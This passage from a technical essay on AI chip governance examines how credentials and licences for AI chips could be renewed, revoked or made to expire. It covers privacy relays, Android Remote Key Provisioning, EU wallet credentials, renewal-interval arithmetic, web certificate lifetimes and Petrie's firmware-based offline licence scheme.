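None of these measures hides the chip's network address. To hide it, the chip can send its request through a relay, a server that forwards the request so that the issuer learns which chip is renewing but sees only the relay's address. If the chip encrypts the request to the issuer, the relay sees the chip's address but cannot tell which chip it is.

According to GrapheneOS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, phones running this privacy-focused version of Android send their requests for attestation certificates to Google through a GrapheneOS relay, unless the owner chooses to contact Google directly.

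A relay for AI chips would have to belong to someone who didn't share its records with the issuer. It would also need to serve many operators, because the issuer would soon recognise a relay that served only one. Even then it would hide only the address, and the enrolment key would still identify the chip.

Relays also conflict with timed location checks, because a detour makes a chip look farther away. An operator that needs to pass these checks must let the landmark server connect to the chip fairly directly.

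### Android's Remote Key Provisioning

Google already withdraws attestation certificates from phones by declining to issue new ones. Its system, Remote Key Provisioning (RKP), replaced one in which at least 100,000 devices shared each attestation key, which protected privacy because the key could not identify any one device. But sharing weakened security, because revoking a leaked key affected every device that used it. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) announced RKP as a way to recover from such leaks and to keep secret keys out of factories. Devices that launch with Android 16 use only RKP (Android Developers, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*).

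Each device generates a permanent key pair, and the manufacturer usually uploads the public half to Google, so the pair works like an enrolment key. Once the owner connects the device to the internet, the device creates a supply of new attestation keys and asks Google's server for a random number. It then signs a request containing that number and the new public keys. The server checks the signature and returns a certificate for each new key, which the device stores. Android gives each app that asks for attestation a different one of these keys.

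The renewal request also lets the issuer check the device's firmware. *Remote Provisioning HAL*, a design document read here in the copy kept by the Android variant OmniROM, explains that the request includes a chain of certificates, one for each stage of start-up. The server issues production certificates only if every stage ran in "normal" mode, which requires the device to have disabled its debugging features and switched on protection against old firmware.

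In 2022 the certificates were generally valid for up to two months. Google now rotates the keys every 14 days, and it can stop issuing certificates to a compromised device. It still publishes a revocation list, and on the Android Developers site it tells anyone who verifies a certificate to check both that list and the expiry date.

An app's server receives details such as the device's model, software patch level and start-up state, along with the certificate for that app's key. It doesn't receive the permanent key, so two apps can't compare keys to work out that they are on the same phone. Keys can be linked only within one app and one 14-day period, according to Google.

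Google's server receives more information. Each request reveals the device's identity, its firmware, the time and, unless it came through a relay, the device's network address. The timing can also reveal something about the owner's behaviour. Android Open Source Project's *RemoteProvisioner Platform Application* describes an earlier version of the software that made these requests. That version checked about once a day whether the device needed more keys, and again whenever an app used one. It normally kept spares, so an app could use a key fetched days before. But if the spares had run out, the app had to wait while the device fetched more. The server would then receive a request seconds before the app's server received a new certificate. An AI chip that renewed on demand would give the same timing clue.

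The issuer may also learn when a device restarts. *Replace the periodic provisioner job at reboot* (Gaur, 2024) changed the provisioning software because it was supposed to check for new certificates at every restart but was checking only on its daily timer.

Google says its server keeps no lasting record of what it signs and builds no long-term profiles of devices, but a phone's owner can't verify this. Independent auditors review the service under a standard for certificate authorities. Google cites their audits as evidence that the service is soundly operated and governed, but not as proof that it keeps no records.

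### Splitting the issuer in two

In 2022, Bires made the stronger claim that Google could not match attestation keys to the devices that requested them, because the server that checked a device's identity never saw the keys. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* shows how the request made this possible.

The phone generated a one-time secret and used it to compute a short code over its list of new keys. It then encrypted the secret and its own identity for the first part of the server. That part confirmed that Google knew the device and that the request was fresh, then passed only the secret to the second part. The second part used the secret to check the code on the list of keys, and signed the certificates. Neither part had both the device's identity and its keys.

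This separation depended on good behaviour inside Google, which ran both parts. Both parts handled the one-time secret, so anyone with a log of it from each could have matched the two parts' records.

Android 14 removed the separation from the request format. OmniROM's copy of Android's *Remote Provisioning Changelog* shows that version 3 of the format has no encrypted part. In source code hosted by the e Foundation, which develops another Android variant, a single payload contains both the device's information and the keys to certify. Google can still separate them after receiving the request, but the format no longer requires it to. The privacy claim in Google's 2026 paper depends on the server not keeping records.

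The change also affects relays. GrapheneOS says its relay cannot decrypt the keys it forwards. The private keys are safe regardless, because they never leave the phone. But the new format has no encrypted part, so a relay that could read the request could also read the phone's permanent identity. If AI chips used a relay, each chip would need to encrypt its whole request so that only the issuer could read it.

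Splitting the issuer would matter most for AI chips whose security processors can't do BBS arithmetic. Such a chip could make an ordinary key for each customer, as Android does for each app. A regulator would check the enrolment key, firmware and location, and a separate organisation would certify the customer keys without learning which chip they belonged to. Both bodies would then have to cooperate to identify the chip behind a customer's key. That would protect the operator but slow investigations into misused keys. Both bodies would also have to be running whenever chips renewed.

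With BBS, splitting the issuer into a regulator and a signing body adds less privacy, because even a single issuer can't recognise a credential when the chip shows it. The signing body still wouldn't learn who owned which chips, only how many credentials there were in each class. The regulator would know everything in the table of disclosures.

Google outlines two ways to remove the remaining 14-day link for identity apps. In one, the app provider's server checks the phone's attestation once and issues its own short-lived certificates, so the bodies that issue identity documents never see anything that identifies the phone, though the app provider still does. A cloud operator could do the same for its chips, but its customers would have to trust its word about the hardware, which is what attestation is meant to avoid. In the other, the phone proves in zero knowledge that it has a valid chain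 of certificates, which Google says would take "non-trivial research and development".

### One-time credentials in the European wallet

The European Union is facing the same problem with people's identity documents. Member states must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, is concerned that verifiers could link a person's transactions. Its *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) presents anonymous credentials as a remedy, but notes that they are not yet widely used.

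The wallet's current solution is simpler. HPI, a German computing institute, explains in its slides that an ordinary digital signature is itself a unique identifier, so a person who shows the same signed document twice can be recognised. The issuer therefore supplies a batch of credentials with different signatures and keys, and the wallet uses each one once. HPI notes that this applies to every signed statement that could link transactions, including those a wallet makes about itself to issuers, and describes the batches as a burden on both issuers and wallets.

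Batches protect people from verifiers who compare records, unless every credential in a batch expires at the same second, in which case two verifiers could match them by their expiry. People are still exposed if the issuer helps a verifier. The issuer has seen every ordinary signature it made, so if it kept copies, it could look up any credential that a verifier sent it.

| System | Two verifiers compare records | The issuer has kept records and helps a verifier |
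|---|---|---|
| Android RKP | Can link keys only within one app and one 14-day period | Can identify the device |
| European one-time credentials | Cannot link signatures | Can identify the holder |
| BBS with common epochs, without tags | Cannot link proofs | Can only narrow the set, using timing and revealed values |

Batches of credentials suit people better than chips. Someone who shows an identity document twice a week would take 15 weeks to use 30 credentials, while a chip that is checked 20 times a day would use them in 36 hours. If the chip requested more whenever it ran low, the issuer would also learn how often customers were checking it. The chip could hide this by fetching a fixed number every week, enough for its busiest week, and discarding any it didn't use.

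### What an issuer gives up by learning less

An issuer can avoid nearly all of this disclosure by publishing updates for chips to download instead of answering their requests. It then doesn't need to learn whether a good chip is switched on, where it is or what firmware it runs.

A chip that downloads only its own 80-byte entry from the issuer's page identifies itself to the web server. An operator could avoid this by downloading the whole file of updates once and passing it to all its chips, which would also hide how many chips it has.

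A public file also shows outsiders how many chips the issuer has dropped, such as forty if the file has 10,000 entries one week and 9,960 the next. With a tree, the entries show which positions the issuer has excluded. If the issuer numbered its chips by shipment to keep the update small, a competitor who knew the numbering could tell which customer's shipment had been dropped.

The larger drawback of a public update is that the issuer collects no evidence from the chips. A chip that has old firmware or has left the country keeps renewing until someone reports it. If the issuer did ask a chip for evidence, it would always learn something from the answer.

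The issuer could try to renew credentials without learning which chip is asking. A chip might renew by showing last week's anonymous credential instead of its enrolment key, together with an anonymous report on its firmware. On its own, this would prevent revocation, because the issuer couldn't tell which requests came from the chips it wanted to refuse. The chip would therefore also have to prove that it was not on the issuer's list of refused chips, as some explicit revocation schemes require. This proof takes a lot of computation, but the chip would make it only once a week and only for the issuer, so ordinary verifiers would still need no list.

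An anonymous renewal would also need a tag like those of Camenisch and colleagues, so that a chip could not collect two credentials in one epoch. The issuer would learn from a timed reply that some approved chip was within 600 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur, and a signed region in the credential would show whether the chip was allowed there. The issuer would still see the total number of renewals and might guess the operator from the network address. Nobody appears to have worked out such a scheme for AI chips, and it would need new firmware and a careful security analysis.

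A more practical compromise is to renew credentials by public update every week and require each chip to identify itself once a quarter. For 10,000 chips, the issuer would receive 40,000 identified requests a year instead of 520,000. It would still know the size of each fleet, though its count could be a few months out of date, and it would no longer see weekly restarts or short periods offline. Its evidence about a chip's firmware and location could be up to 13 weeks old.

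## How often to renew

Shorter epochs make a refused chip's credential expire sooner, but they also require every honest chip to renew more often. Krul and colleagues describe this as a balance between revoking credentials in an acceptable time and not overburdening the issuer. Simple arithmetic can quantify this balance. Website certificates offer practical experience with more frequent renewal, because their maximum lifetime is falling from 398 days to 47.

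### How long a refused chip keeps its credential

Suppose each credential lasts for an epoch of length T, and the issuer decides at a random moment to stop renewing a chip's credential. The time left on the current credential is between zero and T, and averages T/2. With weekly epochs, the chip can still pass checks for three and a half days on average, and for seven at most.

This assumes that the chip collects its next credential at the last moment. If it collects it b days before the epoch ends, and the issuer makes its decision during those b days, the chip already has a credential for the whole of the next epoch. The chance of this is b/T and the extra exposure is T, so collecting early adds b days to the average:

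average exposure after the decision = T/2 + b

The maximum exposure rises to T + b. Chips that renew at random times during the week collect their credentials 3.5 days early on average, so their exposure after a decision averages seven days and can reach almost 14.

The exposure window also includes the time before the issuer learns that anything is wrong. In the earlier example, forty chips were missing for 16 days before an auditor noticed. If that delay were typical and chips renewed at the last moment, the average window would be 19.5 days with weekly epochs and 16.5 with daily ones. Switching from weekly to daily epochs would require seven times as many renewals but shorten the window by only 15 per cent, so more frequent audits would probably be a better use of the money.

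### When renewal is also the check

The interval matters more if the renewal itself can reveal that a chip has moved, as a timed reply can. Suppose each renewal catches a diverted chip with probability q. The chip's first renewal comes T/2 after the diversion on average. Catching it takes 1/q renewals on average, which adds 1/q − 1 further intervals. The average exposure window is therefore

T/2 + T·(1/q − 1) = T·(1/q − 1/2)

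| Chance of catching the chip at each renewal | Average window, weekly renewal | Average window, daily renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 days | 0.5 days |
| 50% | 10.5 days | 1.5 days |
| 25% | 24.5 days | 3.5 days |
| 10% | 66.5 days | 9.5 days |

Doubling the chance of detection at each check shortens the average window slightly more than doubling the number of renewals. If a weekly check catches a quarter of diverted chips, renewing twice as often cuts the window from 24.5 days to 12.25. Catching half of them at each weekly check cuts it to 10.5 days.

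The formula assumes that every renewal is a fresh chance to catch the chip, which is often untrue. A chip that has crossed a nearby border but is still within 600 kilometres of the landmark server will pass every renewal, and so will a copied key kept next to the server, even if renewals are hourly instead of weekly.

### The computation at stake

Suppose an operator has 1,000 chips that each sustain 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The table shows how much computation these chips could do in one renewal interval and the load on an issuer that renews 4,194,304 chips.

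| Interval | Operations by 1,000 chips | Renewals per second for 4,194,304 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.1×10²⁴ | 0.5 |
| 7 days | 2.4×10²³ | 7 |
| 1 day | 3.5×10²² | 49 |
| 1 hour | 1.4×10²¹ | 1,165 |

For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 1,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform that many, so they could complete nearly a third of them in 90 days and about 2 per cent in a week.

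These figures are limits on the chips' work only if an operating licence expires along with the credential. Otherwise, they show how much work the chips could do while still able to pass a customer's or inspector's check.

### Finding the best interval

Let c be the cost of one renewal, including the operator's costs. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which a chip becomes revocable, and h the harm from each day that it keeps a valid credential afterwards. (These letters are unrelated to the c and h of the BBS arithmetic.) If the issuer learns of problems from other sources, the daily cost per chip that depends on the interval is

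c/T + λhT/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so −c/T² + λh/2 = 0, which gives

T* = √(2c/(λh))

Suppose a renewal costs 10 cents, 2 per cent of chips become revocable each year, and each day of exposure does $50 of harm. The best interval is then about 8.5 days. These numbers are invented, and good estimates of λ and h for AI chips would be hard to obtain. Because the formula takes a square root, though, errors in the estimates change the best interval less than proportionally. If the true harm were four times as high, the best interval would halve. An interval twice as long as the best one, or half as long, raises the total cost by 25 per cent.

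If renewal is itself the detector, the second term becomes λhT(1/q − 1/2), and the best interval is

T* = √(c/(λh(1/q − 1/2)))

With the same invented costs and a 50 per cent chance of detection, the renewal interval would be 4.9 days. A weaker check requires more frequent renewal, as long as each repeat has a fresh chance of success.

Both formulas assume that chips become revocable at a steady rate and that harm grows in proportion to time. The second assumption could easily be wrong. If a smuggler needs thirty days of valid credentials to complete a contract, a seven-day window might allow almost no harm and a thirty-day window a great deal. The formulas also assume that the harm ends when the credential expires, which is true only if the smuggler needs to pass checks. Collecting credentials a fixed number of days early adds λhb to the cost but does not change the best interval.

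### The cost of a renewal

Frequent renewal once seemed to require a great deal of computing time. In 2011, *Analysis of Revocation Strategies for Anonymous Idemix Credentials*, by Jorn Lapon and colleagues, compared several revocation methods on one laptop with the same software library. In their version of expiry, the issuer computed an update for every valid credential in every period. Each update took 1.4 seconds, so one round for Belgium's ten million identity cards would have taken about 160 days.

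The last column of this table applies their measurements to 4,194,304 chips, of which the issuer has revoked 10,000.

| Method | Time to show a credential | Heaviest recurring work | Time for the large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 4.2 s | Issuer: 1.4 s per valid credential | 68 days per round |
| Signed list of valid credentials | 1.8 s | Issuer: 1.31 s per valid credential | 64 days per list |
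| Signed list of revoked credentials | 8.6 s | Issuer: 1.5 s per revoked credential | 4.2 hours per list |
| Accumulator | 3.5 to 3.8 s | Holder: 0.02 s per revocation since its last update | Up to 200 s per chip |
| Verifier compares against a list | 1.0 s | Verifier: 0.003 s per revoked credential | 30 s per check |

Showing an expiring credential took 4.2 seconds because the holder kept the exact expiry date hidden and proved only that it had not passed. Lapon and colleagues note that if all credentials share one expiry date, the holder can reveal it. Showing the credential then takes about 0.8 seconds, the same as with no revocation. A shared expiry date therefore reduces computation as well as protecting privacy.

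Expiry is now practical on a national scale, although they concluded that it was not. The issuer can divide the work among many machines, and ten laptops like theirs could have renewed the large fleet in a week. Faster cryptography makes a bigger difference. Their library did not support pairings, and Li and colleagues' pairing-based scheme needs 0.13 milliseconds per renewal, about 10,000 times less than theirs.

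Explicit revocation now takes less storage and bandwidth too. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) estimates that, with a registry of two million credentials, a wallet would need to store only about 125 kilobytes and download the same amount for each update.

The 2011 paper's advice on when to use each method is less dated than its timings. It recommends accumulators where revocation must take effect quickly, and expiry where security needs are lower. Expiry also suits offline verifiers and devices with little computing power.

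Seven requests a second is a light load for a server, so sending messages isn't a serious obstacle to weekly renewal either. Most of c probably comes from gathering evidence, maintaining the operator's software and dealing with honest chips that fail to renew.

### The cost of an outage

If the issuer's servers go down, good chips can lose their credentials. Suppose outages occur at a rate of μ (mu) per day and each lasts L days, which is less than T. If chips renew at the last moment, a share L/T of their credentials will expire during an outage. Those chips will wait L/2 on average for the service to return. If each day without a credential costs the operator d, the average daily cost per chip is

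μ · (L/T) · (L/2) · d = μdL²/(2T)

Like the cost of renewals, this falls as T grows. Adding it to the earlier calculation, for an issuer that learns of problems from other sources, gives

T* = √((2c + μdL²)/(λh))

In the earlier example, suppose a chip without a credential costs its operator $50 a day. One three-day outage a year would raise the best interval from 8.5 days to 23. Long outages matter most because L is squared, so one three-day outage costs as much as 900 outages of 2.4 hours.

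Common epochs do not change this average, but they concentrate the harm in fewer outages. An outage in the middle of the week harms nobody, but if one covers midnight on Sunday, every chip loses its credential at once and the operator has no chips with valid credentials to which it can move its customers' work.

Renewing early protects against outages better than a long epoch does. If every chip starts trying to renew b days before its credential expires and keeps trying, an outage does harm only if it lasts longer than b days, and L² in the formula becomes (L − b)². Starting two days early would cut the cost of a three-day outage to a ninth. In the example, the best interval would fall to 11 days, and the total cost per chip would fall from 6.3 cents a day to 3.6, including the extra exposure.

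### Shorter lifetimes on the web

Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates. These certificates aren't anonymous, but their issuers also have to choose how long they last. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, set the current timetable for shortening lifetimes in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). In April 2025, 25 issuers voted for shorter lifetimes, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five issuers abstained.

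According to Scott Helme, a web security researcher, the maximum lifetime of public TLS certificates fell from 398 days to 200 for those issued from 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029.

The ballot argues that a certificate records what was true when the issuer signed it, and becomes less reliable as circumstances change. It also argues that revocation services can be slow, incomplete or unreachable, while browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. Both arguments apply to chips, which can change hands and which inspectors may check without an internet connection.

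Revocation lists can fail without anyone outside noticing. In June 2026, a database fault caused Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, to leave recently revoked certificates off its published lists (Let's Encrypt, *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials*, 2026). Anyone who relied on those lists could have accepted a revoked certificate. When a renewal service stops working, good credentials expire, which is more disruptive but much easier to notice.

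The ballot also limits the age of the evidence behind a certificate. Issuers could once wait up to 398 days before rechecking that an applicant controlled the website's address, and that limit will eventually fall to 10 days. An issuer of chip credentials would need a similar rule. If it renewed credentials weekly but accepted month-old evidence of location, it could detect a move only about once a month, so T in the detection formula would be a month.

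### From 90 days to six

Let's Encrypt has offered 90-day certificates since 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that 90 days was short enough to encourage automatic renewal but long enough for people to renew by hand. Automation has since become much more common. Let's Encrypt will cut its default lifetime to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

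Let's Encrypt already offers website certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that a thief who steals a website's private key may be able to use it until the certificate expires, because revocation is unreliable. Let's Encrypt has no plans to make the six-day certificates its default, because many customers haven't fully automated renewal. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, introduced them gradually, issuing the first one to itself and planning a trial with a small group of customers to make sure its systems could cope.

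The Taiwanese issuer TWCA, which abstained in the 2025 vote, called cutting certificate lifetimes from 100 days to 47 "too drastic", according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. It feared that websites unable to automate renewal might stop using encrypted connections. Similarly, if chip credentials were voluntary, an operator whose renewals kept failing might stop offering proofs to its customers, and the issuer could then no longer put pressure on it by refusing to renew.

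This experience suggests that weekly renewal is feasible for operators with good automation, which large data centres usually have. It is weaker evidence that isolated sites or small companies with a few servers could do the same.

### Outages at certificate issuers

Let's Encrypt suggests renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life. That leaves 30 days before expiry with a 90-day certificate, 15 with a 45-day one and about 53 hours with a 160-hour one. Software that renews every 60 days will let certificates expire when lifetimes fall to 45 days, so a chip should calculate its renewal time from the expiry date.

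Recent outages have been much shorter than 53 hours. On 16 December 2025 Let's Encrypt could not issue certificates for 45 minutes. Its *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (2025) explains that engineers had changed the network settings on a third of its production machines. That should have been tolerable, but a badly configured health check then shut down access to the databases at both data centres, which shows that a second data centre offers little protection if it contains the same mistake.

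Let's Encrypt deliberately stopped issuing certificates on 8 May 2026 because some of the intermediate certificates that connect its new root keys to its older ones lacked a field that industry rules require (Let's Encrypt, *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026). Issuance resumed after two hours and 26 minutes, according to the timeline in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt Outage History*. Pingoru counts five days of downtime because the incident remained open until 13 May. It also lists a 34-hour period of poor performance in June.

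In July a Zendesk employee reported "Service busy" errors from Let's Encrypt in the forum thread *Degraded performance post-maintenance?*, so a large customer can have trouble renewing even when the service is partly working. Google Trust Services, which issues certificates for Google, also lists an incident that forced it to stop issuing them in February 2026.

These outages would have had little effect on chips that held weekly credentials and renewed them two days before expiry. If the chips had used hourly epochs and renewed at the last minute, they would all have lost their credentials at 16:00 during the December outage, which lasted from 15:45 to 16:30 UTC. An issuer of hourly credentials would need a far more reliable service than the ones that had these outages.

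The servers also need spare capacity to clear the backlog after an outage. With the large fleet and weekly renewal, a stoppage as long as the one in May would leave about 61,000 renewals waiting. Let's Encrypt has a service that tells customers' software when to renew, and in May it used this service to ask holders of affected certificates to replace them early. A chip issuer could use a similar signal to spread out a backlog or bring renewals forward before maintenance.

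### Grace periods

A grace period lets verifiers accept a credential for a short time after it expires. A two-day grace period adds two days to both the average and the maximum exposure, as does collecting credentials two days early. In the BBS design, the verifier would check the proof against last week's epoch number as well as this week's.

Early renewal needs no cooperation from verifiers, so it is simpler for routine use. A grace period has the advantage of letting each verifier decide whether to allow it. A cloud customer might accept a credential that expired yesterday, while an inspector might refuse it. This restores some of the choice that Rivest wanted verifiers to have.

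An issuer could also save grace periods for emergencies. If its servers failed on Sunday, it could sign a notice that week 14's credentials would remain valid until Wednesday of week 15. Operators could carry the notice to offline inspectors. The issuer should keep the key for signing these notices away from the renewal servers, because whatever caused the servers to fail might also affect a key stored there.

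Under a notice of this kind, the forty chips that the issuer flagged on Thursday of week 14 would also stay valid until Wednesday, because verifiers can't tell them from the others. A smuggler might attack the renewal servers to trigger an extension. The issuer should therefore limit how long extensions last and how many it grants in a row.

Long epochs also protect operators from the issuer. *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (2022) objects that short validity periods give issuers too much power. An issuer that keeps a revocation list has to name the credentials it withdraws, but one that relies on expiry can disable every credential within one epoch by no longer renewing them, perhaps on a government's orders. A foreign operator would then have up to a month to appeal or negotiate if credentials were monthly, but at most a day if they were daily.

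### Different intervals for different chips

The best interval is shorter for chips that are more likely to be diverted. It varies with the inverse square root of λ, so a group of chips sixteen times as likely to need revoking as another should renew four times as often. Let's Encrypt already applies a similar idea to certificates for IP addresses. McPherrin explains that these certificates must be short-lived because IP addresses change hands more readily than domain names.

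An issuer could give chips in trusted American data centres monthly credentials and chips sold through unfamiliar distributors weekly ones. But each credential's expiry would then reveal its chip's group, making the anonymity sets smaller.

A neater arrangement is to give every chip weekly credentials but let low-risk chips collect four at a time. A verifier sees only the current week's credential and can't tell how many the chip collected. For most of the month, low-risk chips can keep working through a much longer outage. But if the issuer decides to revoke a low-risk chip, the chip will still have valid credentials for an average of 14 days, compared with 3.5 days for other chips, assuming that both groups renew at the last moment.

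The issuer can't take back a batch of credentials once a chip has collected it. If investigators became suspicious of an operator the day after its chips had collected four weeks of credentials, the chips could keep passing checks for nearly a month. New customers should therefore start with one credential at a time and receive larger batches only after passing inspections.

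## What happens when a chip is not renewed

When a chip's credential expires without renewal, the chip may lose only its ability to prove that it is in good standing, or it may stop computing. A harsher penalty depends less on other people refusing to accept the chip, but it does more damage when an honest operator's renewal fails by accident.

### From a failed proof to a halt

| Outcome | Who enforces it | What a diverted chip can still do |
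|---|---|---|
| It cannot prove good standing | Any verifier who asks for a proof | All its normal work |
| Customers or networks refuse it | Cloud customers, data centre operators and other chips | Work for its owner, alone or on a network that makes no checks |
| It slows down | The chip itself | Part of its normal work |
| It halts | The chip itself | Nothing, unless someone defeats the mechanism |

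A lapsed credential alone does not stop the forty diverted chips from the earlier example from running at full speed. At the assumed 4×10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, they would need about 20 years to perform the 10²⁵ training operations at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. They would be more useful for running existing models, which a lapsed credential does not prevent if the owner doesn't share the results.

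The chips lose value when customers refuse them, because the owner can't rent them to anyone who wants proof of a current credential. They could also be blocked at the network level. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting those links to control which chips can work together. Each chip could check that its neighbour's credential is current before opening a link, which would isolate a refused chip that someone had slipped into a legitimate cluster. If a smuggler owns the whole cluster, though, he holds the chips at both ends of every link, and the check is only as strong as their resistance to tampering.

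Isolation may also become less of a handicap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) notes that DeepMind researchers have trained large models with comparable results using about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed between chips.

O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip that slows itself down could limit a single capability, such as memory transfers, and leave the rest alone. Limiting traffic between chips would hamper training spread over many of them, but a model that fits on one chip would run normally, so an honest operator whose renewal failed could keep serving some customers. A general slowdown to a tenth of normal speed would give the forty chips the computing power of about four. A smuggler could make up the difference by buying ten times as many, if he could find and afford them.

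Any penalty for a missed renewal should end as soon as the chip renews, because accidents may well cause more lapses than smuggling does. If one renewal in 10,000 fails by accident, a fleet of 10,000 chips that renew weekly will have 52 accidental lapses a year. O'Gara and colleagues also describe permanent penalties, such as deleting the key that a chip needs to start up. They propose these as responses to physical tampering, and such penalties would be far too harsh for a missed renewal.

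### How a chip can tell that its licence has run out

A verifier can check expiry against its own clock, so an owner can't get an expired credential accepted by tampering with the chip's clock.

When a chip must stop itself, the issuer can't rely on sending it a command to stop. The chip's owner controls its power supply and every message that reaches it, so the owner could block the command, and the chip couldn't distinguish a blocked command from one that was never sent. The chip therefore has to stop by default unless it has a valid licence to continue. It can use a clock or a counter to track when the licence runs out, or it can request a fresh message from the issuer.

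| | Trusted clock | Counter of work done | Fresh message |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs out | Calendar time | An amount of computation | Whatever the issuer allowed in its last reply |
| A chip in storage | Its licence expires | It keeps its allowance if the counter survives without power | It must ask again when it starts |
| Contact with the issuer | One-way | One-way | Two-way |
| Main drawback | It needs power at all times | Owners can save up licences | A chip can't start while the issuer is unreachable |

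If the chip has a clock, its licence can carry an ordinary expiry date. The clock doesn't need to be very accurate, since an error of 20 parts per million adds up to only about ten minutes a year. But it has to keep running while the server is off and while the chip is in transit, so it needs a battery inside the chip's tamper protection. O'Gara and colleagues add that it must withstand attempts to slow it down by disturbing its power supply or surroundings. If the battery fails, the chip loses the correct date, and the safest response is for it to operate as unlicensed until it receives the time from a trusted source.

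Counters need less new hardware. AI chips already count operations and memory transfers to help programmers find faults, but users can reset those counters. A licence needs a counter that users can't reset and that keeps its value without power. O'Gara and colleagues point out that saving a rapidly changing count too often would wear out flash memory. They suggest saving it about once an hour and using a capacitor that stores enough energy for a last save if the power fails.

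To get a new licence, the chip generates a random number, and the issuer signs that number together with a new allowance. The chip accepts only a licence that contains its latest number. Old licences are therefore useless, and an owner can't collect licences for later because the chip hasn't yet generated the numbers they would need. On an isolated network, somebody has to carry the request out and the licence back in.

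### Petrie's offline licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) is an early and detailed account of how an AI chip could enforce its own licence. The design uses a counter, and Petrie kept it simple so that existing chips could receive it through a firmware update. The chip does not need an internet connection, because an owner could collect the chips' identifiers, email them to the regulator and load the licences the regulator sends back.

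Each licence is a small file with the chip's device ID, a licence ID and the number of clock cycles that the chip may run. The regulator signs the file. When the chip starts, it looks for a stored licence and checks four things:

- the device ID is its own
- the licence ID is higher than any it has used before
- the allowance is reasonable (a negative number, for example, is not)
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the chip's firmware

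If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence's ID, adds its allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and checks for another licence. If there is none, it reports an error and does not compute. Petrie suggests letting the chip store several licences so that it can switch to the next one without interrupting its work.

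Clock cycles are the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Petrie prefers counting them to counting arithmetic operations because every AI chip can do it and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. A chip may have several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. If the readings differ, the chip should discard the rest of its allowance.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. If the chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts

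10¹⁵ / (1.7×10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The licence covers 6.8 days of running at full speed, which may be spread over a much longer period. A chip that sits in a warehouse for a year with an unused licence can still run for 6.8 days when someone switches it on. A chip that runs at half speed takes 13.6 days to use up the licence, but runs the same number of cycles.

### What happens when the power goes off

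In this design, a chip loses the rest of its allowance whenever it loses power. If an engineer restarts a chip three days into a licence, the remaining 3.8 days disappear and the chip needs a new licence. Keeping the allowance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't, and Petrie does not assume existing chips have such memory.

Petrie counts this as a drawback for honest owners, but it would also hinder theft, because nobody can ship a chip to another country without unplugging it. When the reseller switched on his forty chips, their meters would be empty, and he would need forty licences to use them. If the employee who sold the chips had no spare licences to include, someone would have to ask the regulator for forty at once, outside the normal schedule. That might alert the regulator long before an auditor counted the racks.

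The chip must also record which licences it has used. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could restore an earlier copy of its contents. Petrie suggests using fuses, tiny links in the chip that it can burn but never repair. Chips that block old firmware already keep this kind of permanent record, of the oldest version they may run. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits.

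Each new licence has to burn at least one fuse, so the number of spare fuses limits how many licences a chip can use in its lifetime. The figures in the table are for a chip that runs continuously for five years at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

| Spare fuses | Time each licence must last | Cycles per licence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 2.7×10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7×10¹⁵ |
| 261 | 7 days | 1.0×10¹⁵ |

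With 100 fuses, the regulator can issue a licence every 18 days on average. If it issued 6.8-day licences like the sample one, the chip would run out of fuses in less than two years and could never accept another licence.

Restarts make the shortage worse, because each one uses up a licence and therefore a fuse. A chip that restarts once a month to install firmware updates would burn 60 fuses in five years, even with month-long licences and no crashes. A chip with 100 fuses would have 40 left for unplanned restarts. But with monthly licences, a chip could run for up to a month after the regulator decided not to renew it, provided its owner kept it switched on.

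The memory that O'Gara and colleagues describe would remove most of this difficulty. If a chip saved its meter reading every hour and, after a power cut, counted the unfinished hour as fully used, it would lose at most an hour's allowance, or 0.6 per cent of the sample licence. Restarting it would not require a new licence or a fuse. However, a stolen chip would also keep its allowance on the way to its new owner, so a designer has to choose between helping operators who restart their chips often and making theft harder.

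### Saving up licences

Petrie's licences have no expiry date, so an owner could save them up and keep a chip running after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Suppose a chip runs half the time but receives a licence for 6.8 days of use every week. After a year it would have about 25 unused licences, enough to run without a break for more than five months.

Petrie's remedy is to make the chip prove that it has used its earlier licences before the regulator issues more. The chip could include the latest licence ID in its attestation report, and the regulator could allow the chip one licence in use and one in reserve. The reserve is worth keeping because it lets an honest operator keep working during an outage.

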